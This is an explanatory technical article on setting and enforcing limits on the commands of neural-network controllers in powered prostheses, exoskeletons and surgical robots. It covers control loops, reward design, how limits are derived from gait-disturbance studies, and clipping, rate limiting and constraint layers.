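# Bounding the outputs of learned controllers in prostheses and other medical robots, and assuring that the bounds hold

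## How learned controllers drive prostheses and medical robots

A powered prosthesis replaces part of a missing limb with a machine that has its own motor, battery and sensors. An exoskeleton puts similar machinery around an existing limb, and a surgical robot moves instruments inside a patient while a surgeon steers from a console. Each device needs a controller, a program that reads the sensors many times a second and computes what the motors should do next. Engineers have traditionally written this program's rules by hand. Research groups now often build a learned controller instead, replacing some or all of those rules with a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers. They fit the network to recordings of human movement or improve it by trial and error in a simulator. The controller's output, such as a desired ankle angle or a motor torque (turning force), is called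 its command.

A learned controller learns its rule from data, so engineers can't simply read off the largest command it will ever issue. A sensor reading unlike any in the training data can produce a harmful command, which the motor will carry out while attached to a person. Bounding the controller means setting limits on its commands and making sure the limits hold.

### One cycle of a powered ankle

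*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) describes a lower-leg prosthesis with a simple control loop. Two motion sensors, one on the thigh and one on the shin, each measure the angle of their part of the leg and how fast that angle is changing. Together they produce a set of four numbers 100 times a second. A single set is a noisy guide to where the wearer is in the stride, so the controller feeds the network the ten most recent sets, forty numbers covering a tenth of a second. The network outputs one number, the desired ankle angle.

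Nothing has moved yet. A second, much simpler program turns the desired angle into a torque. This is the proportional-derivative (PD) loop, which behaves like a spring pulling the joint towards the desired angle, with a damper to slow it down:

$$\tau = K_p(\theta_{\text{desired}} - \theta) - K_d\,\dot\theta$$

Here θ is the ankle's present angle, θ̇ is its speed, and the two constants K set the stiffness of the spring and the strength of the damper. As an illustration, let the stiffness be 4 N·m per degree and the damping 0.1 N·m per degree per second. If the ankle is at 5°, turning at 20° per second, and the desired angle is 10°, the loop commands 4 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 18 N·m. If the network outputs 60° instead of 10°, the loop commands 218 N·m, about twelve times as much, because it has no way to detect a bad desired angle.

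A learned controller in a powered leg forms a closed loop with the device and the wearer. The motor applies torque, the foot presses on the floor, and the wearer's leg and trunk respond, so the last command has already changed what the sensors measure ten milliseconds later. Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis*, measured how this loop affected a network on a powered leg at Georgia Tech. When the network was given sensor signals recorded while a conventional controller drove the leg, its ankle torques matched that controller's almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement). When the network drove the leg itself, R² fell to 0.80 for ankle torque, and from 0.97 to 0.68 for ankle angle. Shim and colleagues attribute the drop to small deviations that feed into the next input and compound, carrying the leg into states that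 the training data did not cover. Good accuracy on recorded data is therefore weak evidence about the commands a network will issue when it controls the device.

Other devices place the network elsewhere in the control chain. The Georgia Tech network commands torque directly while the foot is on the ground, and joint angles while the leg swings. An arm prosthesis usually reads the electrical activity of muscles in the remaining limb, and its command closes a grip or moves a finger. MIT Technology Review's *The next generation of bionic hands is here* (2026) describes a University of Utah trial of one of the newest experimental hands, which connects to nerves in the forearm. The ninth person to receive the implant was the first to use it at home. An exoskeleton generally commands torque at a joint that the wearer's own muscles are also moving. A surgical robot's command moves the instrument,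 and an error can injure a patient who can neither feel it nor move away.

### Networks, imitation, and trial and error

The ankle network is built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant to get a sum *z*, and outputs max(0, *z*), which is *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise. Majd and colleagues use three layers of 32 such units, which with forty inputs makes about 3,500 weights and constants. The final layer outputs its sum without applying a ReLU or any other function.

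Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Methods for repairing these networks and proving things about them depend on this structure.

Engineers find the weights in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record examples of good behaviour and adjust the weights until the network's outputs are close to the recorded ones, usually by minimising the average squared difference. For the ankle, Majd and colleagues recorded one healthy person walking without a prosthesis and trained the network to reproduce that person's ankle angle from the thigh and shin readings. Shim and colleagues used nearly 30,000 steps' worth of data for each of stance and swing, from 18 people with above-knee amputations. These people had walked with controllers that experts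 had tuned by hand for each person, and the network learned a blend of those controllers, which in places was an average that matched none of them well.

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded answers. Endrei, Földi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to suppress tremors*, who trained a simulated arm exoskeleton for people with Parkinson's disease, give the standard definition. At each time step the network, here called the policy, sees the present state and chooses an action. It receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. Training adjusts the weights to increase the return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones counting for less:

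$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i, \qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

A policy learns from its mistakes, so early training nearly always takes place in simulation. Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control*, trained a hip exoskeleton's network against a simulated human with 304 muscle actuators, which was also learning to walk with the device. Some groups combine reinforcement learning with imitation. In *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026), reinforcement learning first produces a "teacher" that has access to everything in the simulator. A "student" network then learns to imitate the teacher using only the thigh movements that real sensors can measure. The student runs on the device, so any assurance about the teacher would have to be established again for the student.

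### Why designers want learning, and how far it has got

Learned controllers are appealing partly because they save labour. A conventional powered leg makes each joint act like a spring and damper, with different settings for level ground, ramps and stairs. According to Shim and colleagues, finding those settings can take trained clinicians up to five hours per user. Such a leg often also needs a classifier to recognise the terrain. People with lower-limb amputations take 3,000 to 4,000 steps a day, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time gets 30 to 40 steps a day wrong, and each error can unsettle the wearer. A network that goes straight from sensors to commands doesn't need a terrain classifier, which removes this source of error.

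Learned controllers are also attractive where the physics is hard to write down. When an exoskeleton applies torque at a joint, the wearer's muscles change how they work, and a controller that suited the old gait may not suit the new one. Yuan and colleagues trained a network to account for that adaptation, then tested it on eight healthy adults without adjusting it for any of them. All eight spent less energy than when they wore the device unpowered, by 18.3% on average. Compared with wearing no exoskeleton, the average saving was 7.4%, and for two of the eight the assistance did not make up for the energy spent carrying the device.

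Networks also now handle more of the control. Amplitude's *Can Bionic Legs Smarten Up Via Deep Neural Networks?* (2022) reported on a powered leg from Northwestern University with which above-knee amputees completed 96% of their walking trials. The network in that leg selected the spring-and-damper settings and a conventional controller handled the torque, whereas the 2026 Georgia Tech network computes the torque directly.

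These are laboratory devices. Four people wore the Georgia Tech leg, and only one of them was an amputee. In *SMAT* (2026), five people walked on a treadmill in an earlier hip exoskeleton from Yuan's group, with an emergency stop and an operator watching. Majd and colleagues wrote in 2023 that safety concerns were a large part of why adoption remained limited.

It is harder to tell how much learning the products contain. In August 2026 Wandercraft (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared Eve, a self-balancing exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injuries, for use on level surfaces with a trained companion present. The company credits "self-balancing technology" and does not specify whether a trained network computes the joint commands. *Wandercraft Begins Clinical Trials for Physical AI-Powered Personal Exoskeleton*, a post Daher wrote for the chipmaker Nvidia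 during the trials, called the device AI-powered. It also reported that Wandercraft was experimenting with simulation software for its reinforcement learning, but this does not establish what runs on the cleared version. Consumer exoskeletons are marketed as using AI too. Ascentiz's *World's First Modular Exoskeleton for Walking & Hiking* advertises "AI-Driven Precision", which could refer to a network that sets motor torque or to one that only estimates whether the wearer is on stairs. The two need very different assurance.

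### Why training sets no bound

A toy network with one input, the shin angle *x* in degrees, and two ReLU units shows the problem:

$$y = 0.5\,\max(0,\,x) + 1.5\,\max(0,\,x-10)$$

Suppose the training data covers shin angles from 0° to 15°. Over that range, the network's output also runs from 0° to 15° and may fit the recordings exactly. But if the wearer stumbles or a strap slips and the sensor reads 60°, the network outputs 30 + 75 = 105°, which no ankle can reach. Above 10°, the output rises two degrees for every degree of input and never levels off. Training did not correct this because it measured no errors above 15°. Real sensors have a finite range, so a real network does have a largest output, but that value depends on the weights and has to be calculated separately.

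Designers can build a bound into a controller's output. The network of Yuan and colleagues produces two numbers between −1 and 1, one per hip, and the software multiplies them by a preset torque limit. No sensor reading can push the command past that limit, regardless of how the network was trained. Clipping, which replaces an out-of-range command with the nearest end of the range, gives the same kind of guarantee. Both methods limit only the size of the torque, so the controller can still command full torque in the wrong direction.

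Many designers instead put safety into the reward. Ma (2026), in *Design of dynamic adaptive control framework for exoskeleton robot*, does so for a simulated leg exoskeleton that takes muscle signals as input. The reward at each time step is

$$r_t = -w_1\|q_t-q_t^\star\|^2 - w_2\|\tau_t\|^2 - w_3\|\tau_t-\tau_{t-1}\|^2 - w_4\mathbf{1}\{q_t\notin Q_{\text{safe}}\} - w_5\mathbf{1}\{\|\dot q_t\|>v_{\max}\} + w_6\rho_t$$

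The first three terms penalise distance from the target joint angles, large torques and jerky torques. The fourth and fifth are safety terms, which subtract a fixed amount *w*₄ whenever a joint angle leaves its safe range and *w*₅ whenever the joints turn too fast. The last term rewards agreement with the movement inferred from the muscle signals.

Training then maximises the expected return, an average in which better tracking can offset occasional violations. If *w*₄ is 10 and a policy leaves the safe range once in 10,000 steps, the penalty averages 0.001 per step, ignoring discounting. If the behaviour that causes these violations also improves the tracking reward by 0.002 per step, the policy scores higher than one that never leaves the range, and training will favour it. At 100 steps a second, this policy breaks the limit about every 100 seconds. The penalty is also the same for overshooting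 by one degree as by forty; only the tracking term distinguishes the two. A larger *w*₄ makes violations rarer in simulation, though Ma notes that training is sensitive to how the weights are set. Whatever its weight, the penalty applies only in situations that the simulator produces.

When Ma removed the safety terms, the average tracking error barely changed (2.63° to 2.73°), but the measure of torque fluctuation rose from 0.66 to 0.93. Ma does not report how often the joints left the safe range with or without the terms, so the experiment does not show how much the terms reduced violations. Ma ran the experiment entirely in simulation and cautions against treating the results as proof of performance on a real exoskeleton.

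### Three claims about safety

Ma's safety terms apply to the angle and speed of the joints, but the network commands a torque. This difference is easy to miss because people use "safe" to make three different claims.

The narrowest claim is that the command stays within limits. For the powered ankle, this might mean that the desired angle never leaves a fixed range and never changes by more than a set amount between time steps. Because this claim concerns only a number inside a computer, an engineer can establish it without a motor or a wearer.

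The claim that the device moves within limits concerns the actual movement of the joint. The ankle of Majd and colleagues contains a springy mechanism that yields under load, and either the motor or the wearer could drive it into its hard stops. Keeping the desired angle well inside the range does not stop a person's weight from bending the ankle beyond that range. Showing that the device stays within limits requires measurements, or a model of the motor, the mechanism and the forces that the wearer can exert.

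A device can stay within every limit and still be unsafe for the person using it. One wearer in the Georgia Tech study had never used the leg before and loaded it in an unusual way. Peak ankle torque rises with walking speed in the training data, but for this person it fell as speed rose. Each of those torques could be within any reasonable range and still be wrong for the step it was meant to assist. In a milder case, *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Assistance Reduces Squat Effort with a Modular Hip-Knee Exoskeleton* (2026) reports that assistance reduced the energy used in squatting by about 10%, but that the five participants also squatted less deeply.

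A command can also exceed its bound without harming the wearer. If it is out of range for only a hundredth of a second, it may hardly move a heavy joint, and the wearer may never notice. Anyone who wants to conclude from a bound on the command that a person is safe also has to show something about the mechanics of the device and about the body attached to it.

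## Deciding what the limits should be

Engineers choose a limit by working backwards from an injury. They identify the device movement that would cause it and the command that would produce that movement, then write a condition that rules out the command. Risk-management standards for medical devices formalise the same steps.

Take a fall on a powered knee. The wearer falls if the knee gives way under their weight. The knee gives way if the motor applies a large bending torque while the foot is loaded, so the limit is a ceiling on bending torque whenever the load sensor registers weight. Other devices lead to other kinds of limit, as these illustrations show:

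| Harm | Movement | Command | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Prosthetic knee bends under the wearer's weight | Large bending torque | Ceiling on bending torque while the foot is loaded |
| Overloaded joint | Exoskeleton moves a stiff knee too far or too fast | Target angle or torque | Range of angles and top speed for that patient |
| Dropped object | Prosthetic hand opens while holding a cup | Finger opening | No opening while the fingertips sense a load, unless the wearer signals a release |
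| Tissue damage | Surgical instrument enters a protected area | Tip position | Tip stays outside a region marked on the patient's scan |

The link between movement and harm is the hardest to quantify. A limit on bending torque, in newton-metres, depends on how large an error a person can absorb without losing their balance.

### How much error a wearer can absorb

Researchers have measured this by making powered knees misbehave on purpose. NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014) reports an experiment on five able-bodied people and two above-knee amputees. The experimenters made the knee select the settings for the wrong terrain, for varying lengths of time and at different points in the stride. Wearers did not even notice some of the errors, particularly brief ones and those that came while the leg carried no weight. Whether an error upset someone's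 balance depended on when in the stride it happened and on how much it changed the mechanical work done at the knee. Work is torque multiplied by joint speed, added up over time:

$$W=\int \tau\,\dot\theta\,dt$$

The same group then studied mistimed changes of setting (Zhang, Liu and Huang, 2015, *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*). Five able-bodied men and two amputees, wearing safety harnesses, walked between level ground and an 8° ramp while the experimenters switched the powered knee's settings at one of ten moments spread over two strides. Each person did 120 trials, covering four kinds of transition with three repeats of each timing, and nobody had to stop walking in any of them. Switching too early or too late made people unsteady, but the switch was harmless within a window of three to four phases (a stride has five).

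The change in the knee's work that people tolerated varied greatly with the phase of the stride. When the amputees walked onto the ramp and the knee switched most of a stride too late, its work changed by 0.009 joules per kilogram of body weight (J/kg) in single support, when the prosthetic leg alone holds the person up. This change was outside the range found tolerable in the 2014 experiment. In the same trials, the work changed about thirteen times as much, by 0.122 J/kg, while the knee was bending in swing, but this change was within the tolerable range.

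A designer can convert figures like these into a torque limit. Suppose the wearer weighs 75 kg and the error lasts 0.2 seconds. In single support, 0.009 J/kg comes to about 0.7 J. If the knee is turning at 1 radian per second (57° per second), a steady torque error of 0.7 ÷ (1 × 0.2) = 3.5 N·m does that much work, so the limit has to be lower. In swing, the tolerable change is at least 9 J and the knee might turn at 5 radians per second, which allows an error of 9 ÷ (5 × 0.2) = 9 N·m. The calculation assumes that the extra torque doesn't change the knee's speed, and the work figures come from two people. The limit applies to the difference from the correct torque, so the designer also needs a reference for the correct torque in each phase.

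In one amputee's trial, the body's total angular momentum (a measure of how fast it is tipping) left its normal range about 400 milliseconds after the faulty switch. A controller that issues 100 commands a second would have sent 40 more by then. This delay is a reason to limit the command itself instead of waiting for signs that the wearer is losing balance.

In *Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception*, Naseri, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested seven amputees, disturbing each person's prosthetic knee about 168 times. Each disturbance wrongly pushed the knee towards bending or straightening for 200 milliseconds, either just after the foot landed or in single support. The experimenters first tuned the disturbances to each person, recording a setting once the person had given it the same rating at least twice. In the main experiment they applied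 three intensities equally often, and after each pass along an 8-metre walkway the person rated the effect as none, small, medium or large.

Participants' ratings changed over time. One participant rated only 12 of 156 disturbances "large", although about a third of them used settings that this person had earlier put in that category. Naseri and colleagues think that people kept changing how they recovered, which altered both the measurements and how the disturbance felt. Standard measures of balance could not replace the ratings. The margin of stability, which estimates how close the body's moving centre of mass is to the edge of its support, tracked the ratings of only two of the seven participants, and only when the knee pushed towards bending. The angular momentum of the thigh and shin about the knee tracked the ratings of four participants for each direction of push.

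Zhang and colleagues had also found that wearers felt unsteady in some trials where angular momentum stayed normal, but never felt steady in a trial where it was abnormal. A limit derived from angular momentum alone would therefore allow some errors that the wearer can feel. Zhang and colleagues consider the wearer's own report more clinically relevant, since feeling unsteady may lower someone's confidence in the leg.

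These experiments all tested knees, and the evidence on ankles is more indirect. In *The effects of ground-irregularity-cancelling prosthesis control on balance over uneven surfaces*, a controller reduced unwanted variation in ankle torque by 41% in the forward direction and 64% sideways. The wearers' trunk movements became 15% less variable, so ankle torque does affect the rest of the body, but the experiment did not measure how large an error makes someone stumble. Results from able-bodied volunteers also need some caution, because the test equipment changes how they walk. Just wearing the prosthesis in *Once-per-step control of ankle-foot prosthesis push-off work reduces effort associated with balance* made people's steps 30% wider than in normal walking.

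### Three forms of limit

The Arizona State ankle study by Majd and colleagues uses three forms of limit that together cover most of what designers ask for. Here *a* is the commanded ankle angle in degrees, *h* is the thigh angle, and *t* is the time step.

A fixed range keeps every command between two numbers:

$$-14 \le a_t \le 24$$

Majd and colleagues chose this range to keep the ankle from hitting its hard stops, which could damage it, and to prevent a sudden large command from upsetting the wearer's balance. In simulation they set an upper limit of 10°, which they describe as artificially strict, to make the task harder.

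A limit on change compares each command with the one before it:

$$|a_t - a_{t-1}| \le 2$$

They also tried 1.5 in simulation. A network can change its output faster than the motor or the person can follow, and this limit smooths out the jumps. The limit also requires the network to have a record of its last command, so Majd and colleagues added the previous ten commands to its inputs.

A conditional limit applies only in certain positions of the body:

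$$-2 \le h_t \le -0.5 \;\Rightarrow\; a_t \le 1 \ \text{ or } \ a_t \ge 3$$

Some combinations of joint angles may be bad for a particular patient, for instance by raising the risk of osteoarthritis, and a limit can rule them out. For example, when the thigh is between −2° and −0.5°, the command may not fall between 1° and 3°. These ranges are only an example and do not come from any patient's records.

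The fixed range and the limit on change are convex, which means that if two commands are allowed, every command between them is allowed too. Convex limits are easy to combine. If the last command was 23°, the limit on change allows 21° to 25°. The fixed range allows commands only up to 24°, so the two limits together allow 21° to 24°. If the network outputs 30°, the nearest permitted command is 24°.

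The conditional limit is not convex. With the thigh at −1°, commands of 0.5° and 3.5° are both allowed, but their midpoint, 2°, is forbidden. This causes trouble for any method that replaces a forbidden command with the nearest allowed one. If the network outputs 2°, then 1° and 3° are equally near. If its output changes from 1.9° to 2.1°, the corrected command jumps from 1° to 3°, which a limit of 1.5° per step would forbid. The "or" also makes computation harder, because a program that repairs or checks the network has to handle both branches. With *n* such choices there can be 2ⁿ combinations.

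Obeying the rule on the command also doesn't keep the joint out of the forbidden box, because a command can skip from 1° to 3° but a real ankle has to pass through 2° on the way. If the posture itself causes the harm, the controller would have to hold the ankle on one side of the box until the thigh had moved on, but the wearer controls the thigh.

### Degrees per step or degrees per second

The units given for the limit on change are inconsistent. The formula compares two successive commands, so the bound should be an angle, but Majd and colleagues give it as 2 degrees per second, and their supplement once gives it as 2 radians per second. The possible readings allow very different ankle speeds. The table assumes 100 commands a second, the rate at which the study's sensors recorded, and the last column gives the time needed to cross the full range from −14° to 24°.

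| Reading of the bound | Largest change per step | Fastest commanded movement | Time to cross 38° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees per second | 0.02° | 2°/s | 19 s |
| 2 radians per second | 1.15° | 115°/s | 0.33 s |
| 2 degrees per step | 2° | 200°/s | 0.19 s |
| 2 radians per step | 115° | about 11,500°/s | One step |

Measurements of normal walking help to narrow this down. For *Exploring variations in gait patterns and joint motion characteristics in school-aged children*, Bari, Mir and colleagues (2023) filmed 45 boys with an average age of 17. As the foot pushed off, the ankle turned at about 240° per second in slow walking, 325° at normal pace and 329° at a fast pace. A full stride at normal pace took about 1.1 seconds. In that time, an ankle limited to 2° per second could turn little more than 2°, but walking needs more than 30°. Yet the repaired network obeyed the bound and still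 followed the recorded gait closely.

The most likely explanation is that the bound was 2° per step, or 200° per second, which is a hundred times the printed figure. This inference rests on the form of the inequality, the speeds of real ankles and the assumption that the prosthesis received commands as often as the sensors took readings. Majd and colleagues do not state the command rate. At 50 commands per second, the same bound would allow only 100° per second.

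Even 200° per second is slower than the boys' push-off at their slowest pace. The person in the ankle study may never have needed more, since the test device's weight and awkward position encourage slower walking, but a wearer who walks faster might. *Lower limb angular velocity during walking at various speeds* (Mentiplay) also found that the ankle turns fastest at push-off and that its peak speed rises with walking speed.

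A safer way to write such a limit is to state the joint speed and calculate the step from it:

$$\Delta_{\max} = \frac{v_{\max}}{f}$$

Here *f* is the number of commands per second. A top speed of 200° per second allows 2° per step at 100 commands per second and 0.4° at 500. If an engineer upgraded the controller from 100 to 500 commands per second but kept the 2° limit per step, the permitted speed would rise to 1,000° per second.

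### How a limit can be wrong

Even when the units are right, a common mistake is to use one torque limit for the whole stride. In the 75 kg example, a limit of 9 N·m on torque error suits the swing phase but allows more than twice the error that unsettled people in single support. Tightening the limit to 3 N·m throughout the stride protects the standing leg but needlessly restricts the swinging one.

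A ceiling on torque also can't catch assistance that comes late or not at all. *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* reports that a hip exoskeleton misidentified the phase of the stride on fewer than 1% of steps. Wearers hardly felt it when the torque that extends the hip switched off at the wrong moment. The worst error was late or missing torque to swing the leg forward, which caused a mild misstep because people had come to rely on it. The faulty command was close to zero, well within any allowed range, so a designer would need to set a minimum torque for that phase to catch it.

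Averages from other people are another source of error. Bari and colleagues measured boys whose ankles bent about 13° to 15° towards the shin and pointed down by 15° to 23°, depending on walking speed. *Integrating musculoskeletal simulation and machine learning* gives average profiles that are nearly the reverse, with 15° to 25° towards the shin and 0° to 15° down. Majd and colleagues give a range of −14° to 24° but do not state which direction is positive. The range fits the boys almost exactly if positive means pointing down, and fits the average profiles if it means bending towards the shin. Copying the range with the wrong sign for the wearer would cut off the end of the push-off.

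The differences between patients can be much larger than that. In spasticity, muscles tighten involuntarily when they are stretched quickly. *Adaptive Torque Control of Exoskeletons under Spasticity Conditions via Reinforcement Learning* (Chavarrías, Rodriguez-Cianca and Lanillos, 2025) simulates a knee exoskeleton for people with three levels of spasticity. The reflex begins at around 57° per second for the mildest level and 14° per second for the most severe, and the range of knee angles that avoids it shrinks from 115° to 75°. A limit set at the average speed for the three levels, about 33° per second, would be more than twice the speed that triggers the reflex in the most severely affected patients and needlessly slow for the mildest. These are settings in a simulation, but they show how poorly a single limit can suit a mixed group.

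People with limited mobility are also easy to leave out of the data. Lower-mobility users in *The clinical effects of the Össur Power Knee* walked at 0.62 metres per second on average, but the data behind one of the knee's controllers included no speeds below 0.80. These users did not get the extra toe clearance that more mobile users did, possibly because they walked slowly. A limit fitted to the same data would also be based on no examples of walking below 0.80 metres per second.

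How wide to make the permitted range of angles is a matter of judgement. A range that covers every angle in normal walking excludes some absurd commands, such as the 60° in the earlier ankle example, but it still permits any normal angle at the wrong moment, including a foot pointed fully down just as the heel should land. If the range is too narrow, the device stops helping. The 10° ceiling from the simulations would have restricted the boys' normal walking whichever direction is positive. Limits on speed have a similar drawback, since *Examination of the Impact of Strength and Velocity* found that the speed of the ankle's push-off was the most important factor in how fast older adults walked.

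Tight limits can cause the falls they are meant to prevent. King, Eveld and colleagues (2026) report in *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis* that people wearing unpowered above-knee prostheses fell in 54% of deliberately caused stumbles. Able-bodied people, walking faster, did not fall in any of 190 similar stumbles. One possible reason is that some ways of recovering need the knee to add power, which an unpowered joint cannot do. A powered knee can, but a torque limit set from recordings of undisturbed walking may block the torque needed to recover from a trip, as if it were a fault.

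### Who sets the limits for a patient

Majd and colleagues leave it to the patient's orthopaedic doctor or prosthetist to choose the forbidden postures, based on the patient's medical history and needs. They do not describe how a clinician would derive a box with edges at 1° and 3° from a history of joint pain.

*Design and Development of an Upper Limb Rehabilitative Robot with Dual Functionality* (Islam, Assad-Uz-Zaman and colleagues, 2021) describes an arm exoskeleton with several layers of limits. The designers took the ranges of motion from published studies and shaped the metal parts to block movement beyond them. Within those ranges, the operator can change the software's thresholds for angle, speed, force and torque on screen. A therapist can therefore tighten the limits for a sore shoulder, but whoever runs the session can loosen them just as easily, up to the range the metal parts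 allow.

Wearers also set limits. In *Step-to-Step Ankle Inversion/Eversion Torque Modulation Can Reduce Effort Associated with Balance*, a prosthesis applied torques that tilted the foot from side to side. Two participants found the larger torques uncomfortable and asked for less. One then used a range of −1 to 5 N·m and the other −4 to 4 N·m, so their tolerance differed in direction as well as amount. Asking about discomfort is quick and gives limits specific to the person, but it can't detect damage that builds up painlessly over years.

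Another option is to calculate a bound from recordings of the wearer. Gehlhar, Chen and Ames, in *Data-driven Characterization of Human Interaction for Model-based Control of Powered Prostheses*, recorded 37 strides by one person on a powered leg and estimated the forces between the person and the device. They then drew a "tube" around these forces, designed a controller to remain stable for any force inside it, and tested the controller in simulation. The tube describes that person's ordinary walking well, but none of the strides included a stumble, so the forces of a stumble may well lie outside it.

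The calibration that Naseri and colleagues used comes closest to measuring a personal limit directly, since it raises the disturbance until the wearer reports trouble. It needs a harness, a specialist laboratory and a willing patient, and a clinic would probably have to repeat it because the ratings drifted. Some devices have even less evidence to guide the choice of limits. *Effects of an actuated ankle exoskeleton on walking stability in healthy adults* describes the effect of ankle exoskeletons on stability in ordinary walking as still insufficiently understood, and leaves the timing, size and duration of the assistance to future studies. A clinician who has to set a torque limit for such a device today relies largely on experience and on what the patient reports.

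## Limiting the command before it reaches the motor

Once the limits are expressed as numbers, the most direct way to enforce them is to change the command between the network and the motor. The simplest methods take one line of code, while others solve a small optimisation problem at every time step. The more complex methods can enforce subtler limits, but they depend on more facts about the device and its sensors.

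### Squashing and scaling

The last layer of a network can pass its sum *z* through a function that levels off at both ends, such as the hyperbolic tangent, which always lies between −1 and 1. The ankle's range of −14° to 24° has its centre at 5° and a half-width of 19°, so the command becomes

$$a = 5 + 19\tanh(z)$$

No weights or sensor reading can push this command out of range, as long as *z* is a finite number. The drawback is poor resolution near the ends of the range. A *z* of 1.8 gives 23.0°, and raising *z* by another 1.2 adds only 0.9°.

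Hip exoskeletons from Yuan's group scale a normalised output in this way. *SMAT* multiplied the output by 25 N·m, the motor's peak torque, in training and by 10 or 15 N·m when people wore the device. Average peak torques were 8.1 and 12.2 N·m, about 81% of each limit. The training reward penalised outputs above 80% of the maximum, so the hard limit was mainly a backstop.

Unlike the fully trained controller, a version that skipped the last stage of training held its torque at the limit for most of the stride in simulation and reversed it abruptly around the time the toes left the ground. The researchers considered this a safety concern. Every torque was within the limit, but the device receives 50 commands a second, so a 15 N·m limit allows the torque to swing from −15 to 15 N·m within 20 ms.

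Squashing a network's output into a fixed range bounds the torque only if that output is the torque itself. *Neurotremor* (Aueawattthanaphisut, Srichaisak and Ieochai, 2025) describes a wearable device that assists the elbow and thumb. Its network scores how much help the wearer needs, and the software squashes the score into a gain between 0 and 1. The gain multiplies the torque from a PD loop. That torque grows with the distance from the target angle, so a gain of at most 1 does not bound it. The device therefore also limits the size of the torque and its change per step.

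### Clipping and limiting the change

For the ankle, clipping takes one line:

$$\text{clip}(a) = \min(24,\ \max(-14,\ a))$$

Limiting the command before it reaches the motor guarantees the same range as squashing, and engineers can add the limit to any controller without retraining. In *Versatile Exoskeleton Control Supports Elderly Joint Energetics During Hip-Intensive Tasks*, Zhang, Divekar and colleagues (2026) tested a hip exoskeleton on eight older adults. They capped its torque at 22 N·m for safety and to limit heat, although its motors can produce 25 N·m. Its controller uses virtual springs instead of a network, but a cap works the same way for any controller.

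Both methods can let through "not a number", a special value that a failed sensor or a division by zero can produce. Ordinary comparisons with this value come out false, so a line of code such as "if the command exceeds 24, send 24" passes it on to the motor driver. A limiter has to test for it separately and send a default command.

A limiter can enforce the range and the limit on change together. Take the ankle's range, a limit of 2° per step and 100 commands a second. If the last command was 8° and the network outputs 31°, the allowed interval is

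$$[\max(-14,\ 8-2),\ \min(24,\ 8+2)] = [6,\ 10]$$

and the limiter sends 10°. If the network continues to output 31°, the command climbs by 2° at a time and reaches 24° after seven more steps, or 70 ms.

When the limiter measures the change from the last command, at least one command is always allowed. The last command was in range, so repeating it breaks neither limit. This holds if the first command was in range and nobody tightens the range while the device is running.

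### When the limits conflict

Suppose the wearer's weight forces the ankle to 27° while the command is 10°, a difference of 17°. At the earlier PD example's stiffness of 4 N·m per degree, and ignoring damping, the loop pulls the joint back with 68 N·m, even though the command is well within its limits.

A designer may therefore prefer to measure the step from the joint's actual angle, which keeps the command close to that angle and the torque small. But if the joint is at 27°, the limit on change allows only commands from 25° to 29°, and the range allows none above 24°, so no command meets both limits.

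The software then needs a priority rule. If the range takes priority, the limiter sends 24°, a step of 3°, and the loop pulls back with 12 N·m. If the limit on change takes priority, the limiter sends 25°, which is out of range, and the loop pulls back with 8 N·m. Code that applies one clip after the other gives priority to the last one, even if nobody intended that. The right priority depends on the injury each limit is meant to prevent. If a hard stop might break, that is a reason to prioritize the range, whereas the risk of the wearer losing balance is a reason to prioritize the limit on change.

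The conditional limit from the ankle study forbids commands between 1° and 3° while the thigh is between −2° and −0.5°. Combined with a limit on how far the command can change per step, it can trap the command, a problem that checking either limit alone would not reveal. A limit of 2° per step allows a jump from exactly 1° to exactly 3°, but with a limit of 1.5°, a command at 1° can rise only to 2.5°, which is forbidden. Even if the network outputs 10°, the limiter holds the command at 1° until the thigh leaves that range. A thigh swinging at 100° per second leaves it within 15 ms, but if someone stands still with the thigh at −1°, the command stays stuck.

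### Building the limits into the network

The limiter can also form the last layer of the network, so that training adjusts the weights with the limits already in place. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give a formula for limits of the form *l* ≤ *Ay* ≤ *u*. Here *y* is the list of outputs, each row of the matrix *A* picks out one quantity to limit, and *A*, *l* and *u* may all depend on the network's input. The layer computes

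$$P(y) = y + A^{+}\big[\text{ReLU}(l - Ay) - \text{ReLU}(Ay - u)\big]$$

The first ReLU is positive only where a quantity is too low, and the second only where it is too high. The pseudoinverse *A*⁺ converts these violations into changes in the outputs. For a single ankle command, *A* is 1, and the earlier example gives 31 + 0 − 21 = 10°, the same result as clipping.

When the network has several outputs, HardNet's layer leaves unchanged any constrained quantity that already meets its limit, so the corrected command is not always the nearest allowed one. Suppose the ankle angle may not exceed 10° and the sum of the ankle and knee angles may not exceed 60°. If the network outputs 8° for the ankle and 60° for the knee, the sum is 8° too large. HardNet leaves the ankle at 8° and moves the knee to 52°, although the nearest allowed pair is 4° and 56°.

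The guarantee holds only if, for every input, some output meets all the limits, and the rows of *A* are independent, which rules out having more rows than outputs. The range and the limit on change both apply to one number, so the designer must first merge them into a single interval. If that interval is empty, as when the wearer forces the joint to 27°, the formula still returns a number without warning. It gives 24° when the network outputs 31°, and 25° when the network outputs 20°. Min and Azizan prove that, when both conditions hold, a large enough network with this layer can still come as close as desired to any suitable function that obeys the limits.

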